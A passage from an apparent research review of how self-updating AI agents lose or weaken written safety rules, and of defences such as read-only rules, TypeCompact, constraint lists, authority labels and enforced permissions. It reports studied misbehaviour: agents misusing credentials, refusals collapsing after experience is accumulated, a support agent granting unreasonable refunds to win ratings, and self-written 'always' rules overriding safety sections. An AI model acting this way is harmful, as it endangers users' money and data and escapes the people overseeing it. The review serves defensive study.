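| Not at all | 0.289 |

Absorbing the update into the summary moved the agent's decisions 60% of the way from the first figure to the last (0.084 out of 0.140). By this rough measure, the update kept about 40% of the influence it had when the agent could read it in full.

At the end of a task, with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the agent stopped in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary and in 66.6% when it had the full history. It stopped in 77.2% when the oldest text was cut off instead, so shortening alone can't explain the lower rate with a summary.

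Min and colleagues could not tell whether the summary left the update out, distorted it, or kept it in a form that the agent used less. Only in the third case would the text have survived but lost its force. Summarization may also affect safety rules differently from updates that a tool has failed or a step is finished.

### Selection by task score

Any system that ranks entries by how much they help may rank the payment rule low even if its wording is intact, because the rule rarely applies and may also lower the score. Suppose the office agent handles 1,000 tasks, 20 of which involve a payment, and waiting for the user makes three of those 20 miss their deadline. If the rule also prevents one unapproved payment, removing it raises the number of successful tasks by two, even if the score counts that payment as a failure. The score gives a missed deadline the same weight as money sent to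 the wrong account.

ACE's counters could weaken the rule without deleting it. The version of ACE's prompt in *AgentStream* gives the solver each entry's counts and the instruction to "Prefer high-helpful, low-harmful bullets." The solver might then weigh the payment rule, which has at most 20 "helpful" marks, against an email tip that has 400, even while making a payment.

This is only an argument, but So and colleagues tested part of it. In 393 runs, they proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard at each step and used an acceptance rule to decide whether to delete it. The simplest rule accepted a deletion if the agent then solved more tasks in a test batch. A stricter one required a statistically significant improvement. Besides AppWorld, they used a simulated operations service in which the agent had to clear old cache entries without deleting any still in use. One of its safeguards,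 much like the payment rule, required the agent to ask the owner before deleting.

Many of these deletions did no visible damage because another safeguard still prevented the harm. For example, if two playbook entries require confirmation before a payment, the second still applies after the first is deleted. The researchers call such a deletion "masked", and the test measures only the time it saves.

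The probability that each rule accepts a masked deletion depends on

z = g × √n / σ

where g is the gain in success from the deletion, n the number of test tasks, and σ the standard deviation of the change in success per task. The simple rule accepts with probability of about Φ(z), and the stricter one with about Φ(z − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the safeguard costs nothing, g is 0, and the rules accept its deletion about 50% and 5% of the time.

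A safeguard that does cost something is in more danger, and a larger test makes matters worse. With a gain of 0.1 and σ of 0.4, the stricter rule would accept the deletion about 30% of the time with 20 tasks, 47% with 40 and 86% with 120. The larger test measures the gain in success more accurately, and that gain is real. In the simulated service, when asking the owner cost 15 points of success, runs with 20-task batches kept all six agents protected, while runs with 40-task batches left all six unprotected. ("Protected" means that the agent caused harm in no more than 5% of the risky tasks.)

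The table shows how many runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached an unprotected state and how many points of success the agent lost by having all four safeguards.

| Setting | Cost of the safeguards | Simple rule | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 12 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Simulated service, four steps allowed | 0 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Simulated service, three steps allowed | 70 | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

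The agent had only three steps, so asking the owner often left it too few to finish the task. This safeguard was the only one of the four that could prevent the harm by itself. Yet across three models, 15 of 20 proposals to delete it while all four were in place passed the significance test.

The researchers planted every deletion in these runs, so the results show how a score responds to a proposed deletion but not how often an editor would propose one. They still support the argument that scoring edits by task success can remove a useful safety rule, even when the measurement is accurate.

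The remaining rules may also have less force under another model. In one AppWorld run, the acceptance rule accepted three deletions even though it checked for new harm as well as success. The final agent misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but in 57.5% with the weaker Qwen3-30B. Two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, stayed at or below 5%. For DeepSeek, either the owner labels or the matching check was enough on its own. Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the labels. Without them, it misused credentials in 89 of 200 runs, even though other safeguards often remained.

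### Rules that optimizers kept word for word

So and colleagues also ran the prompt optimizer GEPA three times on the AppWorld agent, scoring it on task success alone. All three final versions kept the credential rules verbatim, and none caused harm with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GEPA's reflection model proposed two genuine relaxations of a check, but GEPA kept neither. The runs gave no evidence that selection by score removed or weakened the rules.

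Two of the final versions kept the rules but changed the text around them, turning the template for the agent's notes into an instruction to log in with the stored credentials "whenever needed". With Qwen3-30B, the agent misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs under one version and 5 of 40 under the other, compared with none of 80 under the original. The smaller count could easily be chance, and three GEPA runs are too few to estimate a rate. But the new instruction plausibly competed with the old rules, with DeepSeek following the rules and the weaker Qwen3-30B sometimes following the new instruction.

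*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026), a preregistered study, used ordinary output requirements. The starting prompt told Claude Haiku 4.5 to return a single JSON object (a standard data format) and nothing else, cite its sources, keep answers short, and reply "UNANSWERABLE" when the text didn't contain the answer. The optimizers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad then rewrote the prompt to improve accuracy alone.

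The key phrase of each requirement remained in 61 of 63 cases, but on HotpotQA, violations of the citation rule rose by 11 to 42 percentage points. Han and Kim traced almost all of the new violations to truncated responses. The new prompts led the model to reason at length before answering, and a limit of 200 output tokens cut off many responses before the answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the net increase in violations of the citation, abstention and length rules was at most about half a percentage point.

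This result counts against the broad claim that optimizers erode whatever they aren't scored on. One change in behaviour remained with the larger limit. The model wrote out its reasoning before the JSON object in 26–62% of responses, up from 3%, although the prompt still told it to output nothing else. It had already followed that instruction poorly, since with the original prompt it usually put formatting marks around the object. Han and Kim's phrase search also could not detect softened or contradicted wording, and they tested no safety rules.

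Optimizers can strengthen safety when it is part of the score, as GEPA did with the privacy rules on PUPA. In *SecureForge* (2026), GEPA reduced vulnerabilities in generated code significantly more than MIPRO did.

### Habits learned from harmless tasks

An agent's caution can also come from training rather than a written rule. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether accumulated experience weakens that caution. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds repairing software and summarizing the strategies it had used, with no change to the model's weights. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests when its context did not include the strategies and 54.4% when it did. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

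Telling the agent that its memories were only for reference raised its refusal rate to 66.9%. This suggests the agent was giving its memories too much weight, though most of the drop in refusals remained.

In another test by Shao and colleagues, a customer service agent's behavior was steady until it declined suddenly at round 60 of 100. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This was one simulated run with Qwen2.5-72B, checked on ten questions at a time. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which the agent stores interactions that earned good feedback and retrieves them when a similar request arrives.

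*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* reports a broader test, in which seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, collected experience from harmless tasks only and then faced harmful requests on three benchmarks. Harmful completions rose in all 21 comparisons. On BrowserART, a test of web agents, they rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the differences are small, but it is unlikely that all 21 would go in the same direction by chance.

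A control ruled out prompt length as the main cause. In a related experiment where agents kept learning as they worked, GPT-4o completed 51% of the harmful BrowserART tasks with its experience and 38% when the researchers replaced it with extra background text of the same length. Retrieving more entries from that experience at once made GPT-4o less safe, although each entry was harmless. The entries mostly described how to get things done, as do the 19 tips in the office playbook.

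Lost caution explains only part of the increase. In up to 39% of the cases that the researchers examined for a given model, the experience had mainly taught the agent the correct output format, so it could now finish a harmful task that it had previously tried and failed to complete. Experience of refusing harmful requests limited the harm, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks.

Mao and colleagues showed that measuring usefulness alone can miss this kind of damage. Learning made agents more useful on harmless tasks in 15 of their 21 combinations, but it increased harm on malicious tasks in 17 of the 21. The tasks these agents learned from included malicious ones.

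*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the office agent. It tested a personal assistant that could read a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records, and that updated itself by a method modelled on ACE and similar systems. In one condition, the assistant could edit its own instruction files, which opened with a safety section. Failures in that condition often occurred when the assistant gave a new "always" or "default" rule priority over the safety section. An entry such as "Always pay repeat invoices the same day" could override the office agent's payment rule in the same way.

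In the main result, assistants that had updated themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while those that had not updated themselves failed none. The researchers had searched for tests that would produce this contrast, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures occur. Across all the candidate tests the search generated, assistants failed 32% of attempts with updates and 24% without. Those rates also come from a search designed to provoke failures, but the gap between them is a fairer estimate of how much the updates increased failures.

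## Ways to protect rules in a file the agent edits

The simplest way to protect a rule is to store it where the editor can't change it. The developer splits the standing instructions into a writable playbook and a read-only part, and the agent's software loads both at the start of every task. The office agent's payment rule, entry 20, would go in the read-only part, and the 19 task tips would stay in the playbook. A bad rewrite, a faulty duplicate check or a pruning rule could then ruin the tips but not the payment rule.

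### Read-only rules

Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* describes agents with labelled blocks of text that are always in their prompts. An agent can rewrite its blocks by default, but a developer can make a block read-only. One of Letta's examples is a read-only block of company policies.

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores, collections of text files that appear as folders in the agent's workspace. If the agent tries to write to a read-only store, the file system rejects the attempt. Stores are read-write by default, so the agent can edit the rules in them unless the developer changes the setting. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a read-only store for a whole organization alongside a writable store for each user.

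Unlike Letta's blocks, the files in a store don't enter the prompt automatically. The system prompt includes only a note with the store's name, its description and up to 4,096 characters of instructions from the developer. The agent has to open the files itself, so it could miss a payment rule even if the rule is intact. A developer could avoid this by putting the rule in those instructions.

Reloading protects a rule only if the stored copy is intact. Claude can edit a project's CLAUDE.md when a user asks, and if an edit damages a rule, Claude Code would reload the damaged version after compaction. For company-wide instructions, Anthropic offers a centrally managed CLAUDE.md that individual projects can't exclude.

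Research systems differ in what they prevent the agent from editing. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that can rewrite its own code and prompts but can't delete or demote five core principles. In *ETA* (2026), which covers agents that act in physical environments, the model can propose new strategies, which software tests before use, but it can't rewrite its tools or safety rules. The research agent in *Infinity Machine* (2026) can edit its prompts and playbook but not the programs that score its work. This stops the agent from changing its own scores but would leave a payment rule in the playbook unprotected.

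*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that an agent that can run commands can change its own rules. Blocking the memory tool doesn't protect the rules if the agent can open the same file from the command line. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) therefore requires human approval for any attempt to modify a loaded skill, including indirect ones. It logs each attempt with hashes of the old and new text, which are short fingerprints that change if even one character of the text does. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording a hash whenever the software loads a rule file.

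A read-only rule can still lose to a conflicting entry in the writable playbook, as in the SEABench failures.

### Version history and rollback

Anthropic's memory stores also save a new version of a file with every change, and a developer can look up who made each change and when. There is no restore command, so to undo a change the developer retrieves the old text and writes it back. This works even after the agent has deleted the file, as long as the old version still exists.

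Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and the most recent versions of a current file for longer. An office agent that updates its playbook ten times a day would create about 300 versions in a month. If nobody noticed the missing payment rule for two months, the last version with it might be gone unless somebody had exported a copy.

According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, during dreaming Claude writes a reorganized version of its memory to a new store and leaves the original unchanged, so a person can compare the two and discard the new one.

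These features make a loss reversible, but somebody has to notice it first, and a lost payment rule may cause no visible error. The developer could have code check for the exact text of entry 20 after every update and restore the old version if that text is missing. This check is reliable and takes little compute, but it requires a list of the lines that must be kept.

### TypeCompact

Zerhoudi and colleagues built TypeCompact for files that mix rules with everything else and have to fit within a budget of B tokens. It works as follows:

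1. A classifier labels each line as a constraint, a procedure, a belief (a statement of fact), a preference or a record of a past event. If the classifier is too unsure to choose, the line counts as a constraint.
2. Code keeps every constraint and procedure verbatim. For each constraint it also stores a check phrase, made up of the negation and the object of the rule.
3. Code removes duplicates from these lines. If they still need more than B tokens, TypeCompact stops and returns "UNSAFE".
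4. Beliefs and preferences share the remaining space in compressed form, and placeholders replace past events.
5. Code searches the result for each check phrase. If one is missing, it restores the original line or, if there is no room, returns "UNSAFE".

The smallest safe budget is therefore the combined length of the constraints and procedures. If these take up 240 of the office playbook's 400 tokens, TypeCompact could shorten the playbook to 240 tokens but would not cut it to 200.

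Constraint recall was 100% at half the original size, 95% at a quarter and 80% at a tenth. The best language model reached 53% at half size. Keeping the constraints meant losing other content, and the table shows the percentage of each type that remained at half size in 50 sets of instruction files.

| Type of line | TypeCompact | First half kept | Last half kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 100 | 50 | 58 |
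| Procedures | 100 | 82 | 80 |
| Beliefs | 50 | 75 | 64 |
| Preferences | 51 | 63 | 78 |
| Past events | 84 | 77 | 91 |

TypeCompact lost half of the beliefs and preferences, more than either crude cut did. The office agent, for example, might lose entry 3, which says that supplier invoices arrive in the accounts inbox. The scores come from the same lenient key-word test as before, which counted 84% of past events as preserved even though TypeCompact is designed to replace them with placeholders.

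The perfect score at half size follows almost automatically from the design. TypeCompact copies word for word the lines that the classifier labelled as constraints, and recall covers only those constraints, so a rule that the classifier missed doesn't count as lost. The lower scores at smaller sizes must therefore come mostly from labelled rules that didn't fit.

Reporting a failure matters most in files that consist largely of rules and procedures. When asked to halve files with more than 40% of such content, TypeCompact returned "UNSAFE" in 28% of cases. Without the check in step 5, it appeared to keep every constraint in these files but had dropped 57% on average.

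### Recognizing a rule that looks like a fact

The classifier is the weak point, because step 5 checks only the lines that step 1 identified. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested recognition by writing 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms. GPT-5.4 mini recognized 62% of the rules phrased as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", and a search for words such as "never" and "must" found none of them.

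Recognition rose to 90% when the researchers asked the model what would become unsafe without the line. They call this measure the safety margin:

margin(i) = max over a of [P(unsafe | a, K without i) − P(unsafe | a, K)]

Here K is the whole file, i is the line, and a is an action the agent might take. Without the allergy line, prescribing a form of penicillin becomes much more dangerous, so the margin is large. In practice, GPT-5.4 mini estimates the margin in a single call, and a line that scores above 0.5 counts as a constraint.

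The new question lowered recognition of the other three forms by 4 to 10 percentage points. It is still worth asking in fields where many rules look like facts. About half of the safety sentences the researchers took from US drug labels looked like facts. With that mix of rules, the question would raise overall recognition from about 81% to 92%.

In the medical test with 200 scenarios, TypeCompact with this classifier preserved 95.5% of the constraints, and the agent made the right decision in 97.0% of scenarios. Both figures were higher than with Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries. But simply cutting the policy short preserved 93.5% of the constraints and led to the right decision in 98.0% of scenarios, so TypeCompact had no clear advantage over truncation on this test.

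The word "never" makes entry 20 easy to recognize as a rule. If the user had written "The user approves every payment" instead, a classifier might label it a belief, and step 4 could then shorten or drop it without warning.

### Copying rules out before a rewrite

Another approach is to record a rule when the user first states it. Wang and colleagues tested this on conversation histories, not instruction files. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and copies any side constraint into a separate list. After compaction, code attaches this list to the summary, so a listed rule remains available even if the summarizer omits it.

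The list contained 90.3% to 95.1% of the inserted constraints, depending on the type of history, while the summaries alone kept 1.1% to 11.6%. Telling the summarizer to preserve constraints helped much less than the list. In the chat histories, summaries written with that instruction kept fewer than 40% of the constraints, while the list contained 90.3%.

The researchers also gave a model a choice between two answers, one of which broke the constraint. It chose the acceptable answer about 54% of the time with the summary alone and 93–96% with the list. This was a favourable test, because the list came immediately before the question. In the inbox experiment, where the agent had to act, repeating the rule after compaction prevented only some of the unauthorized deletions.

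For the office agent, the extractor would save the payment rule from the user's original message and attach it after every rewrite of the playbook, so a rewrite couldn't delete it. But because the extractor reads only user messages, it would miss constraints that came from a developer or that the agent learned from a mistake. As described, it also only adds to the list, so if the user later said that the monthly rent needs no confirmation, both instructions would remain.

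Shah and Kathrotia recommend extracting a list of constraints before the agent reads any outside material, so that a malicious web page can't influence the list. After each compaction, a model checks whether every constraint is still in the summary. If one is missing, ordinary code blocks the summary or repairs it. Shah and Kathrotia tested a wider set of such checks on 120 runs with planted faults, including dropped constraints and reused approvals. Checks that needed no model caught 91.7% of the faults, missing only dropped constraints that had been paraphrased. Adding model-based checks raised the figure to 98.3%.

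### Storing authority with each memory

A rule's exact wording doesn't show who had the right to set it, so Zhan and colleagues attach one of three labels to each memory. "Authorized" means the user said it, "attested" means the assistant said it, and "unendorsed" means it came from a tool or an outside document. The agent can still use an unendorsed memory as information, but it needs the user's approval before taking a protected action based on that memory.

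For memories that didn't name their source, correct labels reduced forbidden actions from 50.3% of cases to 5.8%. The agents also carried out permitted actions slightly more often. A general warning that memories may be unreliable worked less well because it reduced forbidden and permitted actions about equally.

When the labels were correct, six of the seven models took the forbidden action in fewer than 2% of cases. GPT-5.4 mini still took it in 33%, so a label works only if the solver takes it into account.

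In a full test, Qwen3.7-Max assigned the labels automatically, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and acted on them. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while successful permitted actions went from 139 to 140. With a sample this size, the true rate of forbidden actions could still be nearly 1%. The success rate for permitted actions was only 40%, partly because Gemini had left many permitted claims out of memory, and labels can't restore missing entries.

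Suppose a supplier's email claims that repeat invoices need no confirmation. In the office playbook, that claim would carry the label "unendorsed", so the solver should not treat it as an exception to entry 20. Even with labels, the editor could still delete entry 20.

Merging entries also causes labeling problems. If the editor combined entry 20 with a tip from the supplier's email, labeling the new entry "authorized" would give the tip the user's authority, and labeling it "unendorsed" would remove that authority from the user's rule. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

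### Keeping protected rules up to date

A rule that the agent can't edit can still go out of date, as Illingworth's instruction about peer-reviewed papers did. Suppose the office agent's user signs up for a new payment service that has its own confirmation step. The agent would still ask for confirmation too, and a user who has to confirm every payment twice may stop reading the requests.

One compromise is to let the agent propose changes without making them. In *EvoAgent* (2026), the agent can read its skills and suggest edits but can't write to them. It can update the user's profile with facts the user has stated, but anything it infers from several conversations takes effect only after the user confirms it. Claude Code has a command that checks instruction files for contradictions and references to files that no longer exist. According to Anthropic, the command proposes edits but changes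 nothing until the user asks.

Human approval protects a rule only if the reviewer notices and understands changes to it. A person who sees a whole rewritten playbook may approve it without noticing that "the user's confirmation" has become "confirmation". This change would be easier to spot if the software showed edits to constraints separately. The reviewer also needs to know why a rule exists, so comments that record reasons help.

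### Deciding what counts as a rule

All these designs depend on a person or model deciding which lines to protect. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, had two security practitioners label 180 lines from CLAUDE.md files. They agreed on whether a line was a security rule for 90% of the lines. Most of their disagreements arose because one of them used a broader definition.

Finding the rules was harder. One practitioner read 50 files in full and identified 95 security rules. A search for words such as "must", "never" and "only" found 63 of them. Many of the other 32 were flat statements, which classifiers also tend to miss.

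A broad definition also has drawbacks. When Zerhoudi and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 mini with a human annotator, the model found 88% of the constraints, but 23% of the lines it labelled as constraints were something else. Every extra line labelled as a constraint leaves less space for beliefs and preferences and makes an "UNSAFE" result more likely.

If a person chooses the read-only rules by hand, no classifier can mislabel them. But an agent can also learn constraints from its work. After a fraud attempt, the editor might add "Never pay into a new bank account without calling the supplier" to the playbook. That rule would start in the writable part, and somebody would have to move it to the read-only part to protect it.

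### From written rules to enforced ones

A model may not follow a rule even when the file preserves it exactly. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and says there is no guarantee that Claude will follow it strictly. To block an action regardless of what Claude decides, the developer has to use a permission setting or a hook, which is a script that runs at a fixed point, such as before every tool call.

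Shah and Kathrotia cite Yan's finding that 84–96% of security rules had no matching control. A language model identified 870 security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files and judged that Claude Code had a built-in control for 16.6% of them. One practitioner's lenient labels gave an estimate of 14.3%. The strictest standard, which requires the control to cover the whole rule, gave an estimate of 4.4%. Yan treats this last estimate as the main result, which leaves 95.6% of the rules without a match.

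Yan counted only controls that need no extra code, so projects may have protected some of the other 96% of rules with hooks or automated tests. Where a rule did match a control, the project may not have switched that control on. The files came from a search ranked by relevance, mostly from recent and little-known projects. The figures apply only to Claude Code.

Few rules match a built-in control. A permission setting can enforce "do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because none checks whether a commit contains a secret.

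A permission setting could enforce the office agent's payment rule if every payment went through one dedicated tool. The developer could make the software ask the user before each use of that tool, which would still work if an update deleted entry 20 or the solver ignored the rule. But the office agent pays by filling in a form on the bank's website, and a simple permission setting may be unable to distinguish the click that sends the money from any other click. The developer would have to write a special check or give the agent a payment tool.

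Enforcement can also fail if other settings override it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* says the software should apply prohibitions before it considers permission modes, hooks, automatic checks or approvals. The system it describes did not yet always do this, although tests confirmed that no later step could turn a refusal into permission.

Each approval also has to cover only one action. Shah and Kathrotia describe research in which agents that retried a task or resumed after a crash carried out a single approved action several times. Suppose the user confirms an invoice, the bank's website times out after accepting the payment, and the agent tries again. The supplier gets paid twice, even though entry 20 is intact and the user confirmed the payment. To prevent this, the software has to record outside the prompt that the agent has used the approval.
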